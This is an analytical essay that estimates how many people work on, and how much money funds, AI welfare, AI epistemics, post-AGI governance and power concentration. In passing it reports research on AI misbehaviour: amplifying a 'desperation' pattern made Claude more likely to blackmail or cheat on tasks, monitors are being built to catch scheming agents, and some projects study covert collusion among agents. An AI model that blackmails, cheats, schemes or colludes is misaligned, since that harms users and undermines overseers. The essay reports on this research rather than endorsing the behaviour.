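The closest outside evidence is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's comparison of how much attention governance documents give to 24 types of AI risk. AI welfare got the least, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*. This supports the view that few people in government work on AI welfare, but it doesn't measure the number of researchers.

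### Checking the estimates against names

The Digital Minds Newsletter is also the best source for a list of people and groups. It comes from people in the field, including Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, and each issue has a section on the main groups' recent work. The second issue, *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, adds two organisations founded in early 2026. At least 16 people at seven groups appear across the three issues.

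| Group | People named | What their work covers |
|---|---|---|
| Eleos AI | Robert Long, Rosie Campbell, Dillon Plunkett, Patrick Butlin, Larissa Schiavo | AI consciousness and welfare only |
| NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy | Jeff Sebo | Animals as well as AI |
| Rethink Priorities (AI Cognition Initiative) | Derek Shiller, Hayley Clatterbuck, Arvo Muñoz Morán | A model for scoring evidence of consciousness in AI |
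| Sentience Institute | Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat, Ali Ladak | Public opinion, and how people relate to chatbots |
| Anthropic | Kyle Fish, Joe Carlsmith | Fish works on AI welfare; Carlsmith also helped write the document that sets out Claude's values |
| Cambridge Digital Minds | Lucius Caviola | Social and governance questions |
| Reciprocal Research | Cameron Berg | Experiments on AI consciousness |

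Some of the 16 clearly do not work full time on AI welfare. Sebo's centre studies nonhuman minds of every kind, and he argues in his recent book for moral concern for animals as well as artificial systems. But the newsletter mentions people who publish, give talks or run organisations, so it probably misses research assistants and junior staff. It also covers philosophers outside the seven groups, such as Andreas Mogensen, who wrote two introductory papers on digital minds with Saad.

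The newsletter names 16 people. An estimate of "a few dozen" full-time people assumes that it leaves out about as many, which seems reasonable for seven groups and a scattering of universities. For the total to reach 100, the newsletter would have to miss five people for every one it names, which is hard to believe when its editors share news across such a small field. A range of 30 to 50 full-time people in early 2026 fits both the names and the three estimates.

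The count is most likely to be too low at the companies. Freitas-Groff noted that 22 of the 123 pages in Claude 4's model card (the report a company publishes about a new model) dealt with the model's potential moral patienthood, meaning whether its interests could matter for their own sake. Anthropic has since published welfare assessments for later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it interviewed the model before release and used interpretability methods to study episodes in which the model switched back and forth between answers in apparent distress. The Claude Mythos assessment included outside reviews by Eleos and a clinical psychiatrist. One or two employees are unlikely to have done all this work alone.

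How many others to add depends on the rule for dual-purpose work. Anthropic's interpretability team found 171 internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions and affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to resort to blackmail or cheat on its tasks. This work is useful to anyone who wants to know whether the model has feelings. But the team didn't claim that it does, and the lesson they drew was about safety, so if we classify people by the main purpose of their work, these researchers stay in the alignment count. At Google DeepMind, Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel have written about how societies could handle deep disagreement over AI consciousness. A paper like that may be evidence of only part of a year's work on the subject.

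Double counting also occurs, though it is a smaller problem. Caviola runs Cambridge Digital Minds from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese's non-technical table already includes. Anyone who adds an AI welfare count to his combined total may therefore count some people twice.

### The people at the Eleos conference

Birnbaum says that about 150 people came to the Eleos conference but that the field has far fewer FTEs. If he is right that fewer than 50 people work on digital minds full time, then at least 100 of the attendees spent most of their working week on something else, even if every full-time person was there. He seems to have been one of those 100. He went to learn how others were thinking about near-term strategies for AI welfare, and left more doubtful that anyone yet has good ways to influence how things turn out.

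Attendance at events varies a lot with how the organisers choose the guests. Earlier in 2025, Eleos held a workshop for about 30 people described in the newsletter as key thinkers in the field. The Mind, Ethics, and Policy Summit that Sebo's centre held in April 2026 drew around 80, but its subject was nonhumans in general. More than 120 mentors and mentees took part in the first round of an incubator run by Sentient Futures, a group concerned with both animals and AI. They worked on 50 projects, only some of which were about AI consciousness or welfare. Depending on the event used, one could defend an estimate of 30, 80, 120 or 150 people for the size of the field.

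The smallest of these figures, about 30, is probably the closest to the number of people who do sustained research, because it comes from a workshop where insiders had to decide who mattered enough to invite.

If each of the 100 part-timers at the conference gave half a day a week to AI welfare, they would add 10 FTEs, which is a lot for a field this size. But half a day is a generous assumption, since many have probably given the subject only a weekend and some reading. They matter more as possible recruits, because they already know the literature and have met the staff of organisations that might hire them. Comparing all 150 people at the conference with McAleese's estimate for technical alignment would make the gap look at least three times smaller than it is, because he estimated full-time equivalents.

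### What had changed by late 2026

The number of organisations has grown faster than the number of people. Reciprocal Research and Cambridge Digital Minds are both new, but Berg had already published experiments on language models' reports about their own experience, and Caviola had already surveyed experts on digital minds and helped start the newsletter. Someone's estimate of a few dozen people probably included each of them before he had an organisation to run. The Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which had produced work on digital minds, closed in 2025. Butlin had worked there, according to MATS's page *Patrick Butlin*, and is now the senior research lead at Eleos. Counting Eleos's new staff without subtracting Oxford's losses would overstate the field's growth.

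Some moves do add people to a field. Campbell worked on frontier policy at OpenAI, including the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, before she became managing director of Eleos, according to MATS's page *Rosie Campbell*. Her move added one person to AI welfare by taking one from work on other risks. It is less clear whether Eleos added anyone when it hired Plunkett as chief scientist in early 2026. MATS's page *Dillon Plunkett* describes him as a former Anthropic Fellow with a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He had already studied introspection in AI systems, so an earlier count of the field might have included him.

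The job advertisements are better evidence, because they describe posts that were new or vacant. In June 2026 Eleos AI Research was looking for scientists to do machine-learning research on the possible well-being of AI systems, and the newsletter reports that it also wanted a head of operations. Earlier in the year Sebo's centre advertised for a full-time researcher, who would also manage its projects, and a part-time research scholar. If Eleos hired two scientists and all the other posts were filled, the field would gain three full-time researchers, one part-time researcher and a head of operations. Hilton's rule of counting only direct work would exclude the head of operations. These posts would add roughly a tenth to a field of 30 to 50 people.

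Training has expanded more quickly. The mentoring programmes MATS, SPAR and the Future Impact Group offered projects on digital minds in 2026, and Neuromatch announced a six-month, part-time scholarship on AI sentience. Cambridge Digital Minds started an online course in May. On MATS's page *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*, Eleos asks for fellows to help it run events, such as a workshop to bring legal experts into the field. Trainees don't count under Hilton's rules, but some of this year's trainees will be in next year's headcount.

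Established AI safety organisations have also begun to take an interest in AI welfare. The Center for AI Safety published a paper and an index on what it calls functional wellbeing, meaning the tendency of models to behave as though some things were good for them and others bad. It found that larger models scored as less happy. If more safety groups do this kind of work, the number of people contributing to AI welfare could rise a good deal while the number who work only on AI welfare hardly changes.

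Birnbaum thought that attention and funding were both rising, partly because the subject was gaining status. The vacancies and courses support the trend he described. A cautious estimate for late 2026 is 35 to 60 full-time people. Where the number falls in that range depends largely on how many researchers Longview has paid to change careers through its two rounds of grants.

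## Counting the people who work on AI epistemics and post-AGI governance

Nobody seems to have published a headcount for AI epistemics or for post-AGI governance. The closest for epistemics is Qureshi's remark in September 2025 that "only a handful of projects" were building AI tools to help people reason and coordinate. That could mean very different headcounts, since a project might be two people with a grant or a company of thirty. Qureshi hoped that a few hundred people would take up the work, so the number at the time was presumably well below that.

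80,000 Hours gives no headcount in its profile of gradual disempowerment, the slow handover of control to AI, but it names four organisations where readers might research the subject. McAleese's tables list a total of 33 FTEs at these four (Coefficient Giving appears under its former name, Open Philanthropy), but most of those people work on other things. The profile's reading list names 14 people. Four of them, Davidson, Hadshar, Drago and Laine, are already in the power concentration count, and others, such as Christiano, mainly work on alignment.

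The closest figure for post-AGI governance comes from *Macrostrategy research*, a career review that 80,000 Hours published in April 2026. Macrostrategy is research into which large problems and opportunities lie ahead, how to rank them, and what a good future would look like. 80,000 Hours estimates that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that number.

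Macrostrategy and post-AGI governance overlap, but they aren't the same. Someone who forecasts how fast AI will improve is doing macrostrategy, while a lawyer who drafts rules for AI systems that sign contracts probably isn't. The review lists eleven organisations where a person might do this research. Eight of them are in McAleese's tables, with 63 FTEs in total, including all ten at Redwood, which mostly works on alignment and control. So "dozens" probably means two or three dozen people rather than eight dozen.

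### Dividing the fields into parts

With so little to go on, it helps to break each field into parts small enough that someone could list the people in them.

AI epistemics consists of building tools and defending against AI that persuades or deceives people. Qureshi divides the tools into those for finding out what is true, such as fact-checkers and forecasting systems, and those for reaching agreement, such as AI negotiators or systems that verify whether each side is keeping its promises. The people working on defence are much harder to count. None of the organisations in McAleese's tables seems to exist mainly for this purpose, so these people are scattered among evaluation groups, AI companies and universities.

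MacAskill's list of six areas in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* is a good starting point for post-AGI governance. Three of them belong here: AI rights, the governance of projects to build superintelligence, and deep space. Preventing autocracy belongs under power concentration, and AI for reasoning belongs under epistemics. The sixth, deciding what character AI should have, overlaps with alignment and several other fields. Gradual disempowerment isn't on his list but has to be counted somewhere, and it fits here as a fourth area because its remedies are mostly institutional.

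Space is the only one of the four parts with a proper published estimate, and the count depends heavily on who is included. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, 400 to 500 people work directly on the subject, including academics, corporate strategists and staff of national and international agencies. Fewer than five were researching it with the very long-term future in mind, and together they might have amounted to no more than one full-time person. Counting all 400 to 500 as part of post-AGI governance would make that field about three-quarters the size of technical alignment.

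The narrow figure is the right one here because only some work on space governance addresses the reason space is on the list. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, also by MacAskill, argues that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make the lead permanent by claiming resources in the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. Working out which private claims would break the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is very relevant to that risk, but managing orbital debris, which occupies many people in space governance today, has little to do with it. MacAskill says that the relevant parties don't seriously discuss proposals for governing rapid expansion into space, presumably because they think it has almost no chance of happening within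 10 to 30 years. If he is right, very few of the 400 to 500 are working on this problem, though some of them will draft the treaties that would have to contain a solution.

The estimate is also old. Moorhouse published the profile in February 2022, and the count seems to date from then, although 80,000 Hours has since updated parts of the page. According to the forum post *Space Governance is not a cause area*, the small group interested in the long term founded the Space Futures Initiative and the Center for Space Governance, but then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had funded the Space Futures Initiative, collapsed. Many of the people seem to have moved to AI safety or to research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). The narrow number could easily have risen and fallen again since 2022.

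Work on AI rights overlaps with work on AI welfare. Forethought distinguishes welfare rights, which would require people to treat AI systems well, from economic rights, which would let the systems own themselves and be paid for their work. Economic rights don't depend on whether the systems have feelings, just as corporations can sign contracts without being able to suffer. People who work on welfare rights should therefore stay in the AI welfare count, and only the lawyers and economists who work on contracts, property and liability for AI systems should be counted here. There can't be many of them, given that 80,000 Hours knew of only a handful of people working on any aspect of how society should treat digital minds.

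The governance of superintelligence projects has the opposite problem, because many people work close to it. It covers who should build superintelligence, who should control it, and how other countries could get a say. Forethought suggests, for example, that the Netherlands, Japan and other allies of the United States could gain bargaining power by expanding their role in making chips. A Dutch official who promotes the chip industry for the sake of jobs would be helping with this, but shouldn't be counted. Staff at AI policy institutes are harder to judge, and nobody has published what fraction of their time they spend on this subject. If the 500 people in McAleese's non-technical total spent a tenth of their time on it, that would add 50 FTEs, probably more than the rest of post-AGI governance combined.

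### Re-sorting McAleese's tables

Re-sorting the organisations in McAleese's two tables by subject gives five that seem to work on epistemics or post-AGI governance: the AI Objectives Institute (16 FTEs), Forethought (8), the Cosmos Institute (5), the Meaning Alignment Institute (3) and Formation Research (2). Together they have 34 of the 1,109 active FTEs in the first version of his post, or about 3%.

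Three of the five are doubtful:

- The Meaning Alignment Institute studies how to find out what people value so that AI systems can act on it. McAleese files it under value learning, and it could just as well stay in alignment.
- The Cosmos Institute gives grants and fellowships to people who build AI, as well as doing research. Under Hilton's rule of counting only direct work, some of its staff would drop out.
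- Forethought also works on power concentration and on the speed of AI progress, so perhaps half of its time belongs here.

The AI Objectives Institute is a clearer case. It built Talk to the City, which uses language models to summarise what large groups of people say and is definitely AI epistemics. But the institute accounts for nearly half of the total of 34, which would be 18 without it.

The count could also include three more organizations. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which led the work on gradual disempowerment, has 5 FTEs in the technical table. The AI Futures Project, known for its forecasts of how AGI might arrive, and the Center on Long-Term Risk each have 5 in the non-technical table. The latter two are on the macrostrategy list, but neither works mainly on any of the four parts of post-AGI governance.

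| What is in the total | FTEs | Share of 1,109 |
|---|---|---|
| The five organisations | 34 | 3.1% |
| Without the Meaning Alignment Institute | 31 | 2.8% |
| Also without the Cosmos Institute | 26 | 2.3% |
| Also with only half of Forethought | 22 | 2.0% |
| All five, plus ACS | 39 | 3.5% |
| Also with the AI Futures Project and the Center on Long-Term Risk | 49 | 4.4% |

The total more than doubles from the strictest version to the most generous, but it stays below 5%. Moving these rows also barely changes the alignment count, because only 5 of the original 34 FTEs, or 10 if ACS is added, come from the technical table, which totals about 600.

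The tables miss some of the people who work on these two fields, so 2 to 4% is not a reliable estimate of their share of everyone who works on AI risks. McAleese searched for AI safety organisations, so he found groups in neighbouring fields only if they describe themselves that way or know people who do. Eleos AI is in neither table, although it had at least five staff a few months later. Gooen's Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute is also missing, as is FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company on Forethought's list of earlier work. Three of the eleven organisations on the macrostrategy list (Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Foresight Institute) are absent too. The re-sorted tables can show that some people work in a field, but if they list nobody, often the most likely reason is that nobody searched for groups in that field.

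### Building a count for 2026

A better count would take an afternoon or two and start with a list of the organisations in each part of the two fields. The researcher would record names from their staff pages instead of totals, so that anyone who appears twice is easy to spot, and would use what each person published or built in the past year to estimate how much of their time went to the subject. The researcher would then ask someone inside each organisation to correct the estimates, as some of McAleese's readers did for him.

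The rough count below uses McAleese's figures where he has them and guesses where he doesn't. Staff pages should replace both. It follows these rules:

- A person counts if the main purpose of their work falls in one of the parts described above. General misinformation research, orbital debris and ordinary chip policy are out.
- The unit is the FTE for 2026, so three months of work counts as a quarter.
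- Nobody counts twice. People already in the alignment, power concentration or AI welfare counts stay there for the time they spend on those subjects.
- Support staff are out of both counts, as far as public figures allow. Grantmakers and trainees are out of the low count.
- The low count includes only work that a named person or organisation is known to do. It takes half of McAleese's figure where an organisation has mixed interests or the figure looks high.
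- The high count adds doubtful organisations, and allowances for people whom nobody has listed.
- Companies count only if they build tools for public or collective decisions, and only in the high count.

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid people $25,000 to $50,000 to spend twelve weeks on pilot projects in epistemics and coordination. A twelve-week fellowship counts as 0.23 of an FTE in the year it takes place. But this programme ran from July to October 2025, so the 2026 count includes only fellows who turned their pilot projects into full-time jobs, at one FTE each. The high count allows for ten of them.

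The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems and people can cooperate. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 14 doctoral students, chosen from 240 applicants. Some of their projects belong under misalignment, such as one on how AI agents might coordinate covertly and another to build tools for catching agents that collude. The foundation also supported a three-month programme in Cape Town for ten fellows, described in its *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The suggested topics ranged from the safety of systems with many agents to gradual disempowerment and AI for human cooperation. Fourteen students for a year and ten fellows for three months make 16.5 FTEs. If half of that counts as AI epistemics, the programmes add about eight FTEs to the high count.

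| Field | Who | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemics | AI Objectives Institute | 8 | 16 |
| Epistemics | Forethought, in part | 1 | 2 |
| Epistemics | Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and FutureSearch | 1 | 10 |
| Epistemics | Cosmos Institute and Meaning Alignment Institute | 0 | 8 |
| Epistemics | Projects that continued after the 2025 fellowship | 0 | 10 |
| Epistemics | Cooperative AI fellows | 0 | 8 |
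| Epistemics | Defences against persuasion and deception | 0 | 15 |
| **Epistemics** | **Total** | **10** | **69** |
| Post-AGI governance | Forethought, in part | 3 | 5 |
| Post-AGI governance | ACS | 3 | 5 |
| Post-AGI governance | Formation Research | 2 | 2 |
| Post-AGI governance | AI Futures Project and Center on Long-Term Risk, in part | 0 | 5 |
| Post-AGI governance | Others who study gradual disempowerment | 0 | 5 |
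| Post-AGI governance | Space resources | 0 | 4 |
| Post-AGI governance | AI rights, apart from welfare | 0 | 5 |
| Post-AGI governance | Superintelligence projects, at policy institutes | 0 | 10 |
| **Post-AGI governance** | **Total** | **8** | **41** |

Forethought has four FTEs in the low count, half of McAleese's eight, and seven in the high count, after removing one for the time that Davidson and Hadshar spend on power concentration. The split between the two fields is a guess. The one person in the low count for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and FutureSearch is Gooen. The figure of four for space assumes that the 2022 estimate of fewer than five people still holds and that all of them now work on it full time, which is generous. The figure of five for AI rights is one reading of "a handful".

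Some of the zeros in the low column are certainly wrong. Somebody must be working full time on how to protect people from manipulative AI, for example, but there is no list to count from. In the high column, about half of the 69 FTEs for epistemics and 15 of the 41 for post-AGI governance are allowances with neither a list nor a published estimate behind them. If policy institutes put 50 FTEs into the governance of superintelligence projects, instead of the ten assumed here, the high total for post-AGI governance would be 81.

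The geometric mean of the low and high estimates, which Hilton's count also used, is a reasonable single figure. It gives 26 people for epistemics and 18 for post-AGI governance. Both are consistent with the little that 80,000 Hours has published, though "a handful of projects" and "dozens" would fit almost any number between 15 and 60. The ranges are more reliable than these single figures.

The rule about companies could change the count more than all the other rules combined. Qureshi cites the "deep research" tools that OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell as evidence that AI can already help people draw conclusions from large amounts of information. If everyone who builds such products counted, AI epistemics might employ more people than technical alignment. A strict reading of neglectedness would include them, but Qureshi expects the market to produce forecasting tools for financial traders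 and to neglect forecasts on other subjects and tools for reasoning about ethics. Including the product teams would therefore mostly measure work that will happen anyway. It is probably better to leave them out and check every year whether any of these companies has started selling what the small groups are trying to build.

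## Counting the money

Many foundations publish the recipient, date and amount of their grants, so the records for estimating a dollar total are better than those McAleese had for staff numbers. Adding up the grants still requires a series of judgements, and in a field that receives a few million dollars a year, almost any one of them can double or halve the total.

### How to turn grants into a total

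Any total has to start with a list of funders, and the fullest recent one is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs an online platform for funding projects, many of them in AI safety, and revises the bulletin as it learns more. The summer version omitted the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors for work on AI safety and governance, mainly in Asia and Europe. The November 1 version lists it at $100 million for 2026.

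A broader definition of the subject would bring in other funders, such as Humanity AI, which has no row in Manifund's table. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists grants of $500,000 each to the Council on Foreign Relations, to inform public discussion of AI, and to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with community researchers. A count of all work on who controls AI would have to include at least some of that money.

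The next step is to classify each grant by subject, because a fund's name is a poor guide to what its grants support. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* covers 11 grantees, who share more than $5 million. Apollo Research is using its grant for technical alignment, to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming. The California Institute of Technology is using its grant to detect biological threats, which falls outside technical alignment.

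Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, invests in companies that work on AI and biosecurity. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that its AI policy funding stays independent of any financial interest in those companies. Manifund cites the charity's forecast, which came from Coefficient, that the investments will reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. This money would count as malaria funding if sorted by final recipient, but a good part of it would count as AI funding if sorted by purpose.

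Each grant also has to be assigned to one or more years. Coefficient is giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. An analyst could enter the full amount in the first year or half in each, and either is fine if every field is treated the same way. Inconsistency distorts the figures for small fields more, because a single three-year grant entered all in one year can look like a boom followed by a collapse.

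Money that passes from one fund to another should count only once, when it reaches the people who do the work. The total should also include an allowance for private grants and for safety research that governments and AI companies fund themselves.

McAleese went through most of these steps in an earlier overview of AI safety funding, last updated in January 2025. He put Coefficient's 2023 spending at about $46 million and estimated that four AI companies spent another $32 million a year. He calculated the company figure by multiplying the size of their safety teams by twice the typical salary.

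### What the funders give

The table shows Manifund's figures, in millions of dollars, with the summer estimates for 2026 beside the current ones. The totals are column sums.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 (summer) | Expected in 2026 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 200 |
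| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 10 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | not listed | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 3 | 4 |
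| **Total** | **566** | **1,793** | **1,852** |

The summer version listed Coefficient's 2025 giving as $400 million rather than $409 million. The total for 2026 hardly changed between the two versions, partly by luck. Longview's figure fell by $150 million, but Astralis's $100 million and higher figures for several smaller funders offset most of the drop.

The Longview figure shows how rough the "expected" columns are. According to a footnote in the summer version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The compiler doubled that half-year increase of $177 million to get about $350 million.

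There are two problems with this. Large grants don't arrive evenly through the year, so the first half may say little about the second. The starting figure is also odd. Longview's total goes back to 2018, yet Longview says it directed more than $60 million in 2025 alone, more than twice as much as in 2024. If 2024 came to nearly $30 million, the two years together would account for almost all of the $89 million and leave next to nothing for the six years before. Perhaps the $60 million includes causes other than AI, such as nuclear weapons. Or perhaps the $89 million was out of date, in which case some of the apparent increase was older money, and the compiler doubled that too. The November figure of $200 million comes from hiring materials that Longview has since removed, and is a target. (Longview now gives more than $75 million as its total for 2025, so the 60 in the table may be low as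 well.)

The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is also an extrapolation. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. AI resilience covers biological threats, cyber threats, the effect of AI on young people and the safety of models. Even if the foundation pays out the whole $250 million, much of it won't go to alignment.

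Coefficient's $1 billion is its own figure, but it covers catastrophic risks in general. By November, its public database listed only 88 grants for 2026, worth $287 million. Manifund found three large commitments missing from the database: $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, the Redwood money, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding them in full brings the year to about $527 million, little more than half of what Coefficient planned. The Resolution grant alone is slightly larger than the combined 2025 amounts in the table for all the other funders.

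The 2025 figure for Coefficient is probably too low for the same reason. Manifund added up 189 grants from Coefficient's fund for transformative AI, worth $324 million, and 43 from its fund for global catastrophic risks, worth $85 million. Coefficient later said it had committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and field-building, more than the database shows for the whole AI fund.

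Forecasts for the smaller funders have been too low as well as too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, expected its main round to give out $14 million to $28 million, but recommended $63 million after Dustin Moskovitz joined as a second donor. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that several donors share, raised the forecast for its first round from about $20 million in the summer to about $45 million, but had not published any results by November.

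Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row, and a few overlaps are easy to find. Coefficient has donated to BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety work and makes small grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund's platform, equal to about a third of Manifund's own row. Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main funders, is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and had offered around $5 million for Lightcone's. About $2 million more in Lightcone's round comes from the Long-Term Future Fund. If all of this money and the whole of BlueDot's $11 million were counted twice, the excess would be about $50 million, or less than 3% of the total, so Manifund is right that the overlap doesn't matter much at this scale.

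More importantly, the table covers AI safety broadly, and nobody has separated technical alignment from governance, security and training across these 13 funders. The $566 million for 2025 is therefore closer in scope to McAleese's combined count of about 1,100 people than to his 604 technical staff. The total also leaves out the AI companies' own spending, which would add a great deal to alignment and less to most of the small fields.

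### The $4 million for power concentration

Hadshar wrote that, as of September 2025, the only public grant round she knew of on AI-enabled power concentration was a $4 million programme, though more money was available privately. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, opened the call for proposals in 2024, partly to find out who was working on the problem, and made 13 awards. It published the programme's terms and results in *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*.

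The institute offered "up to" $4 million and hasn't published the amounts it awarded. It expected most projects to ask for $100,000 to $500,000, so the 13 awards could have cost as little as $1.3 million. Projects could also run for up to three years, so the programme's annual spending could be anywhere from about $400,000 to $4 million.

The institute also understood power concentration more broadly than Hadshar did. Its call for proposals describes a scenario in which superintelligent systems take over and no human is in charge, which is misalignment. It also suggested topics such as income redistribution, new ways to find out what the public wants, and AI assistants that are loyal to individuals. Counting the whole programme under power concentration would therefore include some money that belongs elsewhere.

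To find out how much, we can sort the awards by what the recipients proposed to do. Nine of the 13 have published summaries, two of which don't name the recipient. In the table, we classify each by its main purpose and judge whether it would fit within Hadshar's narrow boundary of extreme concentration driven by AI.

| Project | Recipient | Main purpose | Fits the narrow boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
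| Index of how AI enables power concentration under different kinds of government | Not named | Power concentration | Yes |
| Review of mass-surveillance law, and likely routes to concentrated power | Not named | Power concentration | Yes |
| Articles on how AI developers gain political, military and media power | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Power concentration | Perhaps |
| Investigations of who controls AI, and data on company lobbying | CalMatters and The Markup | Power concentration | Perhaps |
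| Guidance on weighing national security in antitrust cases about AI | Institute for Security and Technology, with the Institute for Law & AI | Power concentration | Perhaps |
| Forecasts and tests for the risk that power structures become permanent | Formation Research | Post-AGI governance | Perhaps |
| Simulations to test defences against AI manipulation | Mila | AI epistemics | No |
| Call for research on safeguards that users can't strip out of open models | Center for AI Safety | Technical safety | No |
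| A system that lets publishers keep control of their data and charge for its use | OpenMined | None of the four fields | No |

Five of the nine awards (56%) are mainly for work on power concentration. Post-AGI governance, AI epistemics, technical safety and one other topic each have one award (11%). Under the narrow boundary, the share for power concentration is 22% if only the two clear cases count and 67% if the four doubtful ones count too.

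Counting awards by main purpose, the programme put about $2.2 million into power concentration, assuming that the institute spent the full $4 million, the awards were of equal size, and the four without summaries were divided in the same way as the rest. The narrow boundary gives $0.9 million to $2.7 million. If all four awards without summaries were for power concentration, the main-purpose share would be 9 of 13, or 69%, and if none were, it would be 38%.

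Some of these classifications are debatable. The antitrust project could be ordinary competition policy, and the Formation Research project might belong with power concentration, since Hadshar's concern is a small group that can't be removed. The safeguards project is in its category because making open models safer would let more people have them, but the researchers it pays will mostly work on preventing misuse. With only nine grants, moving one changes a category's share of the grants by 11 percentage points. A larger study should have two people classify the grants separately and report how often they disagree.

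There was at least one other public round, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on July 2, 2026. Longview gave no total but expected typical grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million a year. Two grants at the top of that range would match the Future of Life Institute's whole programme. Longview wanted proposals that focused tightly on how AI could lead to extreme concentration of power, and discouraged proposals on related subjects such as AI safety in general or existing inequality.

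Even so, Longview's twelve priority areas cross the boundaries between fields. One area, AI tools that inform citizens, includes platforms for collective deliberation and falls under AI epistemics. Another, how to tax and redistribute income if AI does most of the work, falls under post-AGI governance. A third, detecting AI systems with secret loyalties, closely resembles alignment auditing. If Longview publishes its awards, an analyst will have to read them one at a time to sort them by field.

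The problem is larger with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which divided its 2026 round into a Main Track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. It had expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million in the Freedom Track but recommended $31 million, the most of the three. The track's name is weak evidence of what its grantees do, and most of the fund's money goes to reducing existential risk from AI. There is therefore little basis for counting the full $31 million, nearly eight times the size of the Future of Life Institute's programme, as money for power concentration. If a tenth of it were for power concentration, that would be $3.1 million, which would roughly double the public total for the field.

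The $4 million figure is therefore a poor estimate of funding for work on power concentration in 2026. It was a fair upper limit on the public money Hadshar knew about in 2025, but the field has probably received more since then, both from Longview and through grants that nobody has labelled as such.

### Money for AI welfare

The usual figure for AI welfare funding is Birnbaum's estimate of low millions of dollars. Like his headcount, it is an informed outsider's impression, and "low millions" could mean $2 million or $5 million. The published calls for applications are consistent with the estimate but don't confirm it.

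The Digital Sentience Consortium issued the 2025 call that Freitas-Groff announced. Longview hosted the consortium and worked with the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. Longview doesn't seem to have published how much the three funders awarded in total.

When Longview Philanthropy's Digital Sentience Fund launched, it publicly reported that it still needed donors for about $2.5 million of proposals that it had vetted and that were ready to start. These included career changes for policy professionals in Britain and the European Union, a book tour for the philosopher Jonathan Birch, and early work on a new think tank.

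This $2.5 million is the amount that good applicants asked for and didn't get, rather than the size of the field, so it should be added to whatever the consortium paid out. Other donors may have funded some of the proposals since then, in which case counting both their grants and the $2.5 million would count the same projects twice. The figure shows that the field could have used more money than it received in 2025, at least in the judgement of a funder who wanted to raise more. On the same page, Longview said that its main bottleneck was a lack of talented people.

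In 2026 Longview held another round, which closed on July 24. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, it expected typical project grants to be between $50,000 and $2 million. It also offered research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years, and stipends for people moving into the field, but again gave no total. Suppose it made ten project grants averaging $300,000 and appointed ten research fellows at $100,000 a year. The round would cost $4 million in its first year, about as much as Birnbaum's figure for the whole field. Those numbers are invented, but they are well within the ranges Longview advertised, so "low millions" could soon be out of date.

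Some of this money will also be hard to assign to a single problem. The call invited proposals on how legal and political systems might respond to AI that has preferences and makes choices, and on the risk of gradual disempowerment. A lawyer who designs a new kind of company for AI agents could receive a digital minds fellowship and spend two years on post-AGI governance. The call also covered the character of AI models and whether developers can train them to be compassionate, which overlaps with alignment.

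Outsiders can't easily check the total. By November, the Digital Sentience Fund no longer had a working page on Longview's website, and Longview's private funds are open only to people who give more than $100,000. Longview offers to tell interested donors about its grantees, so a donor could probably get a better number than a researcher can. The total also omits AI companies' own spending on welfare assessments. Anthropic pays for such work itself, and the cost could be large compared with a few million dollars of grants.

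### AI epistemics and post-AGI governance

Neither of the other two fields seems to have a published total. A few individual grants show that the amounts can be small.

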